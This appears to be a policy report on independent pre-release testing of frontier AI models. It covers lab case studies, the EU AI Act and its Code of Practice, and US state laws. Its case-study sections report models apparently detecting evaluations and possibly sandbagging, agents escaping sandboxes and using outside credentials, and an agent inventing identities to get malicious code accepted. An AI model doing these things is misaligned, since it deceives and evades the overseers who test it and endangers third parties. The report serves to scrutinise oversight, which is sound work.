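SecureBio found no clear jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%, but it did worse than its predecessor on two other tests. Sequitur Research found large improvements. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Sequitur's test, which required the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design checks on the results.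 The two groups measured different skills, so both may be right, and a developer that hired only one would have missed the other's findings.

The cyber test results were also mixed. Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier. On 1 December, UK AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built without deliberate weaknesses. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the accompanying blog post report that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, found a way to break in.

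Results like these are getting harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 raised the possibility that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how its models will behave in real use. thezvi suspects that Astra did worse on some of the biology tests because it detected them, which is possible but unproven. If models behave differently when tested, a few more days of outside testing will help less than they used to.

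### Who decides what a finding means

METR's part in the Mythos 5.2 system card had less effect than SecureBio's work. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate Anthropic's AI research. METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Some of its evidence came from Anthropic, which reported that the model had solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that METR did not seem able to run many tests of its own.

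Anthropic's safety policy also has a lower threshold, which is met when AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three, though that estimate was for a newer internal model. thezvi objected that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling with figures so close to two. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

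Critics could compare Anthropic's decision with METR's estimate; otherwise they would have had only the company's own. It is unknown whether METR's estimate influenced the filing. METR could publish an estimate, but Anthropic decided both times whether the threshold applied.

Some outside tests end without a conclusion. METR's evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol could act autonomously was inconclusive, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. System cards can also omit part of a release, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking omitted GPT-5.4 Pro. A count of tested models therefore needs to record which version the outsiders examined and whether they reached a conclusion.

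### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In Seoul the year before, Google had promised to explain how outsiders took part in its risk assessments. In an August 2025 open letter, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside groups had tested the model.

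Google later disclosed which kinds of risk the outside testers examined and that the longest test lasted between three and five weeks, but it still did not name the testers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The version the institute lists is labelled "Preview 05-06", which suggests a date of 6 May, when the public had already been using an earlier version for more than a month. If the testers had seen nothing before then, Google's "before release" referred to a later release date than most users would assume. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to testing by CAISI, though nobody has shown that the lawmakers' letter influenced that decision.

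xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public, and one of them, Anthropic's Samuel Marks, complained that xAI had departed from the practice of other major developers. xAI published a model card the following month. It also told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests.

The criticism of xAI is good evidence of an expectation among developers, because it came from employees of rival companies, who appealed to what the industry normally does. However, they complained mainly about missing documents, which a developer could fix by publishing the results of its own tests, with no outsider involved.

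### GPT-5.5 and the unverified repair

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI had not been able to properly test whether the company's fix for a serious jailbreak worked. None of the public pledges required a second test. Transformer nevertheless argued that relying on OpenAI's word might have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer was, given the danger models now pose to national security. It also praised OpenAI and its competitors for letting outsiders test their models at all.

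Transformer's criticism set a higher standard than the pledges did. It assumed that outsiders should test the model and also asked them to test the version customers would get. OpenAI cited other outside red-teamers in its defence, and so accepted that its own assurance was not enough.

OpenAI has since met part of the demand. SecureBio was able to retest the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it, and on work by Apollo Research. But Transformer's complaint was about cyber safeguards, and a retest by a biosecurity group does not establish that UK AISI can now check the final cyber safeguards.

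### Mythos 5.1 and the missing British test

UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, but other outsiders did. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access. Anthropic says an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low in severity. British officials were therefore objecting to the exclusion of a particular examiner rather than to a lack of outside testing.

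They did so mostly in private. The Financial Times reported that officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In public, the Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and added that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model before release just the week before. The statement invited comparison with Anthropic's main rival and may have been a mild rebuke.

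Anthropic did not reply to ITPro, and it had still not explained its decision when Ticong (2026) reviewed the case on 10 September in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but that cannot be the whole reason. Ticong points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

One possible explanation for the missing British test is the American government's request to test new models first, which became public later that month. Another is what UK AISI had found a few weeks earlier. In 122 runs of a cyber test, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept malicious code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute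 had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that its security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened containment. That pause might explain the missing test even if Anthropic had no wish to avoid another embarrassing report, but nobody has established which explanation is right.

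Because of the omission, the institute that had documented the earlier misbehaviour could not check the improvement before launch, though it was well placed to do so. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

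UK AISI returned as a tester for Mythos 5.2. By then the American government had dropped its objection to British testing, which explains the return at least as well as British criticism does.

### The five tests applied

**General practice.** American developers come close to meeting this test. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly have outsiders test their major models, and Google and xAI say that they do too. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* lists CAISI's agreements with those four and Microsoft, but the agreements don't show that CAISI tested any given model. The evidence is weakest for Meta. It let METR assess its internal models in early 2026, but it has no announced agreement with CAISI, and the index doesn't mention outside tests for Llama 4.

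Government examiners are involved more consistently than private ones. UK AISI has examined most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models discussed here, while the private groups change from one model to the next. Chinese developers do not meet the expectation of outside review. Only one of the three in the index reported outside testing, by a body that answers to a ministry, and the index lists no private examiner for any of them.

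**Criticism of lapses.** Some of the criticism American developers face comes from people whose opinion should matter to them, such as British officials, lawmakers and researchers at rival companies. Transformer's complaint about GPT-5.5 is especially strong evidence that people expect outside review, because OpenAI had broken no public promise. But both 2026 objections concerned UK AISI, so they are better evidence that people expect a government institute to see the model than that they expect METR or SecureBio to. In China, the relevant reactions would be those of Chinese officials, customers and rivals. An American nonprofit noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not mention outside tests, but that is not evidence of what those people expect.

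None of the four American companies claimed to have no duty to outsiders. Google said it had kept its commitments, OpenAI pointed to other testers, and xAI said it had commissioned outside testers. Anthropic gave no reason, which is less informative, but it did not reject the British institute's role and later let it test again. These answers are consistent with a norm of outside review, but also with ordinary public relations, since denying the duty would have brought more bad publicity than a vague assurance. Z.ai also treated outside examination as normal when describing its tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba said nothing, which isn't evidence either way.

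There is little evidence that American developers comply with outside review when it hurts their interests. OpenAI let SecureBio publish an unflattering result, and Anthropic readmitted UK AISI after the institute had embarrassed it. Both were real concessions, but in these cases neither company postponed a launch to let an outside reviewer, government or private, finish. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had not verified the repair, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 although Apollo had reached no formal view. For Chinese developers, a critical report from Z.ai's examiner would be a good sign, and Z.ai's terms would allow the examiner to publish one without asking permission.

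Two newcomers, xAI and Z.ai, report outside testing. xAI, founded in 2023, is the youngest of the leading American developers, and Z.ai reached the frontier comparatively recently. Both had signed the Seoul commitments (Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu AI), which do not require outside tests, so if their accounts are accurate, both did more than they had promised. The index mentions no outside testing for R1, the model that made DeepSeek, another newcomer, famous around the world.

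## What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it does not expressly require any developer to let outsiders examine a model before release. Most of those developers have signed a voluntary code that also calls for outside evaluators, with two exemptions. Neither the Act nor the code requires official approval before release.

### Article 55 and recital 114

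The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Article 55 sets out the duties. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* summarises them as state-of-the-art model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, serious incident reporting, and adequate cybersecurity. The evaluations must include adversarial testing (red-teaming), but Article 55 does not specify who must do it.

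Recital 114 addresses outside testing before release more directly. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they create no duties of their own. According to *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, providers should perform the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" placing a model on the market for the first time. Adversarial testing can take place, as appropriate, through "internal or independent external testing", so a company may use its own staff. The Commission could argue that only outside testing is "appropriate" for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the duty would then rest on the words "as appropriate" in a recital.

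Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement fairly describes what signatories of the Code have agreed to do, but it goes further than the wording of Article 55.

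The Act's timing depends on when a company places a model on the EU market, which may not be the public launch date. Supplying a model to a few business partners in Europe would probably count as placing it on the market, but a release confined to American partners might not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can also count if it is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

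### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts began drafting the Code in October 2024 and wrote three drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to an initial consultation and 354 on the first draft. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* refined the commitments and kept the same objectives. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

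The rules on outside review are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Under its Appendix 3.5, signatories ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", in addition to the company's own staff, test the model.

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to conduct the full risk assessment and mitigation process at least before they place a model on the market. The appendix sets no deadline of its own, but it is part of the rules for that process. Read together, the two provisions make outside evaluation before release the general rule for signatories.

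The evaluators must test for each systemic risk that the company identifies. Every signatory has to consider at least four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large groups or powerful people believe or do.

The four outside examiners named for GPT-6.2 Astra tested it for biology and cyberattack risks. A signatory to the Code, such as OpenAI, cannot satisfy Appendix 3.5 by hiring a single biology laboratory, however good. OpenAI may still have complied, either by arranging other tests privately or by relying on an exemption for the remaining risks.

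### Who qualifies as an evaluator

Under the Code, an independent external evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management. It must be free to reach its own conclusions, with suitable contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. It needs expertise in the risk it is evaluating, experience in testing models and adequate information security. If it will see commercial secrets, it must agree to protect them.

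The definition does not specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. A large consultancy such as Accenture could probably lose Anthropic as a customer without serious harm, so it might count as financially independent despite the joint business that other evaluators object to. A small nonprofit that relies on one developer's contracts might not, even if its researchers are more sceptical of the developer.

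In June 2026, about a year after the Code came out, the AI Office was still developing independence and qualification requirements for evaluators. It invited experts to help at an online workshop provisionally planned for 15 July (the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)). Until the AI Office settles these requirements, each signatory has to judge for itself whether an evaluator is independent enough, and is expected under the Code to explain its choice to the AI Office.

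### The two exemptions

A signatory may skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may also disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
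3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

The company must know the reference model well. That model must also either have gone through the full assessment process, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. A company can therefore compare a new model with one from early 2025 that no outsider tested, provided it has no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

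The other exemption covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint any, it may go ahead, but it must count the lack of outside tests as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

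This exemption is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but a company could abuse it. Evaluators might turn down a project because the developer offers too little time or insists on controlling what they publish. The Code does not directly address what happens if a company's search for evaluators fails for such reasons. But it requires adequate time and access, which suggests that a company offering less has not made a proper effort. Apollo Research had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. A signatory that offered evaluators that little time and then claimed there was a shortage of them would have a weak case for the exemption.

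A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify the exemption in writing to the AI Office. This is an advantage over an informal expectation because the regulator learns of omissions that signatories report honestly, though the public may not.

### Access and time

Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Evaluators should also receive relevant information about the training data and the results of earlier tests, and enough computing power to repeat their runs. Signatories may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

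In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The Code's examples help, but nearly all of them carry the same qualification, so a developer could offer an ordinary interface and argue that it was enough for the risk in question.

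The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is a benchmark, not a fixed minimum, so an evaluator repeating a familiar test might reasonably need less. SecureBio took 15 weekdays to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access to final report. Its experience testing several earlier OpenAI models may have saved time, but Astra also changed during that period. The shorter tests common in 2025 and early 2026, some lasting a week or less, are much harder to reconcile with the Code.

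If a company finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, the Code also requires it to add safeguards and then analyze the risks again, including through model evaluations. It need not repeat work that is still valid. The Code may therefore require outsiders to test a major repair to the safeguards, unless one of the exemptions applies. OpenAI might answer that outside red-teamers did this for GPT-5.5.

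### The report to the AI Office

Before launch, each signatory has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, and it may proceed only if they are. The company sets the criteria and makes the decision. It then explains its reasoning in a document called the Model Report, which must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements and the evaluators' control over publication;
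- the access and resources that the evaluators received;
- whether and how their findings influenced the decision to proceed.

The company must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. By the time the full report arrives, the public could have been using the model for three weeks, or copying its weights if the company had published them.

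The report goes to the AI Office without redactions, except where national security laws that apply to the company require them. For example, an American developer may be unable to share its model's results on the US government's classified cyber benchmark.

Signatories to the Code publish a summary of the report only if necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code does not give evaluators who test a model before release a general right to publish their findings.

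### Outside access after release

Evaluators get stronger protection once a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

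A company may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. For instance, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. The company can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of a finding. These protections are close to the "safe harbor" that researchers requested in 2024, but they cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted.

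CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and signatories discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before deployment. But Measure 3.5 applies in addition to the evaluation due before release, so a company cannot replace that evaluation with a promise of free access later.

### Signatories and non-signatories

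The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluation. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. It must show by other means that it has met its obligations. It could do this with outside tests or by arguing that its own staff did work of the same quality. Meta can therefore lawfully rely on internal testing if it can convince the Commission that the testing is good enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, as the law firm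 Bristows notes.

Signing the Code makes it easier to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that skips an outside evaluation has broken its commitment, but the Commission would still have to establish an infringement of the Act before fining it for failing to evaluate the model properly. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Withdrawing would free it from Appendix 3.5 and leave it in the same position as Meta.

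The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. GPT-5 does not qualify for the later deadline because OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025.

### How industry practice can raise the legal standard

Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Code repeatedly calls for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". This standard rises as developers and researchers improve their methods, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027.

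The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Measures that the Code calls "appropriate" will often have to be state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

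Suppose that three leading developers start giving outside evaluators six weeks with a helpful-only model, and the evaluators find dangers that shorter tests missed. Other providers then accept the longer tests as the best available method. This makes the tests best practice, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice. A fourth developer that offers one week through an ordinary interface will find it harder to call its evaluation state-of-the-art, even though nobody has amended the Act or the Code. The same evidence could be used against a developer that never signed the Code, because the term "state of the art" comes from the Act.

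A signatory must update its Model Report, even for a model already on sale, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code gives a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example of such grounds.

This mechanism gives a voluntary practice limited legal force. Under the Code, state-of-the-art practices are those that work best, so a practice does not qualify merely because it is common. A developer could also argue that "state-of-the-art" describes the quality of a test, not who performs it. The glossary weakens that argument by including governance, which can cover the choice of an independent evaluator, but it binds only signatories. The Commission, and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice, would have to decide what the term covers.

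Another danger is that developers will be less generous to evaluators, knowing that whatever one company offers may become the legal minimum for all of them. Rivals could agree informally to keep best practice low, but they would have less control over the state of the art, because academic researchers and government institutes can advance it without them.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

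For the first year, the Commission could talk to developers about their duties but could not enforce them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials held four or five meetings with the company but did not get access to the model, while OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough (the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

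The table shows the main powers and what each could do to a launch.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | None by itself |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | None by itself |
| Article 93 | Request safeguards, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Can limit or end the model's availability |
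| Article 101 | Impose fines | A deterrent only |
| Implementing regulation, Article 5(3) | Order urgent interim measures | Can keep a model off the market |

Under Article 91, a request for information must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers (European Commission, consolidated text). Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient to assess compliance (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board first in either case.

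The Commission can demand deeper access than almost any developer has given voluntarily. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mentions source code, model weights and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission may also tell the company to switch off logs that would show what the Commission's testers are doing. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

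When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude anyone, but many of the most experienced evaluators have worked for the companies they would be examining. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

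Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. This provision does not mention Article 55, which covers model evaluation, so read literally it does not let the Commission tell a company to carry out a missing evaluation. The Commission could still demand safeguards if its own evaluation raised serious concern, ask for the model's withdrawal, or fine the company.

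Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

### Whether any of this is approval before release

The AI Act allows a company to launch a model unless the Commission intervenes, whereas an approval system would require an authority's agreement first. The Commission does not have to read the Model Report before the launch, and the company can go ahead without waiting for a reply.

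The interim measures come closest to a power to stop a release in advance. Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can prevent a company from making a model available if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an initial look at the evidence suggests that the company has infringed the Act. The Commission may know about a model before its release, because companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

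This power is for emergencies in individual cases. It requires an apparent infringement, urgency and a risk of serious damage, so neither a dangerous model nor a missing outside evaluation is enough by itself. A company might also challenge the power in court. The Commission based the regulation mainly on two provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that lead to fines, and a ban on a launch arguably goes beyond such details.

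It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model is released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. That position is hard to reconcile with the duty to report a model still in development. It also makes it doubtful that the AI Office could insist on examining an unreleased model that had stayed in its test environment.

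### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The legal publisher Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent by 26 August.

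One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

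The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that judging them takes great expertise and enough time. The guidance creates no new legal duty, but a company takes a risk by ignoring it. It may prove more important than the questions, because developers can learn from it what the regulator expects before any court has interpreted the Act.

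On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to the August requests. In Lisbon Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step, although Punto Informatico calls the requests an investigation.

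### A more capable model

Suppose a signatory plans to launch a model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. It scores far above the company's previous models on tests of hacking and biology, so the company cannot claim that it is similarly safe for those risks. A schedule that follows the Code might look like this:

1. Around Christmas, if the company has no evaluators yet, it opens a public call for 20 business days.
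2. From 25 January to 19 February, outside evaluators test the model for 20 business days, with access to a helpful-only version.
3. By 15 February, the company has confirmed its general safety framework, which the Code requires at least two weeks before a launch.
4. In the last week of February, the company considers the findings and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, which will probably delay the launch.
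5. On 1 March, it launches the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report. If the AI Office accepts an interim version, the full report is due by 22 March.

If the evaluators conclude that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and the company disagrees, the company must describe what part the disagreement played in its decision, but the evaluators cannot stop the launch. The Commission could order interim measures only if it saw an apparent infringement. It would therefore have difficulty acting against a company that had followed every step and reached a reasonable but mistaken conclusion. It could more easily stop a launch if the company had ignored strong evidence, since the company might then have failed in its duty to assess and reduce the risks.

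### A minor update

In May, the same company releases a version that is faster and cheaper to run. Its benchmark scores and safeguards are unchanged, and the March model can serve as the reference because the AI Office has received that model's report. The company may skip outside evaluation and need not offer evaluators free access to the new version, but it still has to explain to the AI Office why the update meets the conditions.

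New tools can materially change what a model can do, even if its weights stay the same. For example, an update might let the model control a computer for days at a time. If the new tools undermine the company's original case for accepting the risks, the company must complete a new assessment before releasing the update. Outside evaluators must take part unless an exemption applies.

A series of small updates is harder to judge, because each may add too little capability to matter on its own. The Code appears to let a company compare each update with the previous one, even if no outsider tested that previous update, provided that it went through the rest of the assessment process. After five such updates, the company could be selling a model much more capable than the one the evaluators examined. The requirements to leave a safety margin and to consider any other sign of increased risk should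 prevent this, but the company is the first to apply them.

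## Legal duties in American states and in China

No American state requires an outsider to test a frontier model before release. California requires large developers to disclose how involved outsiders were in their risk assessments, New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of each large developer from 2028. China requires a security assessment and a government filing before a generative AI service opens to the public, but the process mainly concerns the content the service might generate.

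These laws impose different kinds of duty. Under a disclosure duty, a company must tell officials or the public certain facts, and doing so is enough to comply even if the facts are unflattering. Under an audit duty, it must let an independent party check its conduct against a standard, possibly long after a launch. Under an approval duty, it may not launch until an authority agrees. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

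### Which developers the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

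The laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. None of the three laws covers a company that trains a dangerous model with less computation than the law's threshold. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

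Developers sell the same models nationwide, so a few large states can set the rules for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard. DLA Piper (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but notes that the laws focus on transparency and reporting and place few limits on developing or releasing models. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Congress could override state laws, though a revised federal bill would displace only weaker ones, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

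### California's disclosure law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must include the company's approach to "using third parties" to assess both these risks and how well its safeguards work.

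A developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the moment it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
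- the other steps it took under its framework.

A system card that contains this information is enough. The law does not require the company to name the evaluators, say how long they worked or publish what they found. A company can lawfully report that no outsider was involved. The framework rule requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, and it could satisfy that rule by saying that it hires outside evaluators when its own staff lack the expertise. It could follow that approach for years without hiring anyone.

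California considered requiring yearly third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, but the final law has no such requirement. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly described amendments that would have required the audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

SB 53 turned the industry practice of publishing safety information into a duty, but left outside testing optional. The legislature found that publishing frameworks was already a best practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently. When xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, researchers at rival companies could only criticise it. If a large developer did the same now with a model above the threshold, California could seek a fine.

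### When a model counts as deployed

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes publishing the weights and giving access to selected partners. It does not include giving access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can send a model to METR or UK AISI without publishing a report first.

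The definition puts the deadline before the public launch, but the exact date can be unclear when business partners get early access. If Claude Mythos Preview was above the threshold and Anthropic's early partners were using it to secure their own software, the report may have been due when the first partner got access, weeks before Anthropic published its system card. Anthropic could argue that the partners were mainly evaluating the model. The statute does not explain how to classify a partner that both uses a model for its own work and evaluates it.

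California officials may also learn something about a model before it is deployed, because large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Developers write them themselves, and the law doesn't provide for an outsider to check them.

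### Breaking one's own framework

SB 53 supports outside testing most strongly, though indirectly, by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company fails to do so, only the state's attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

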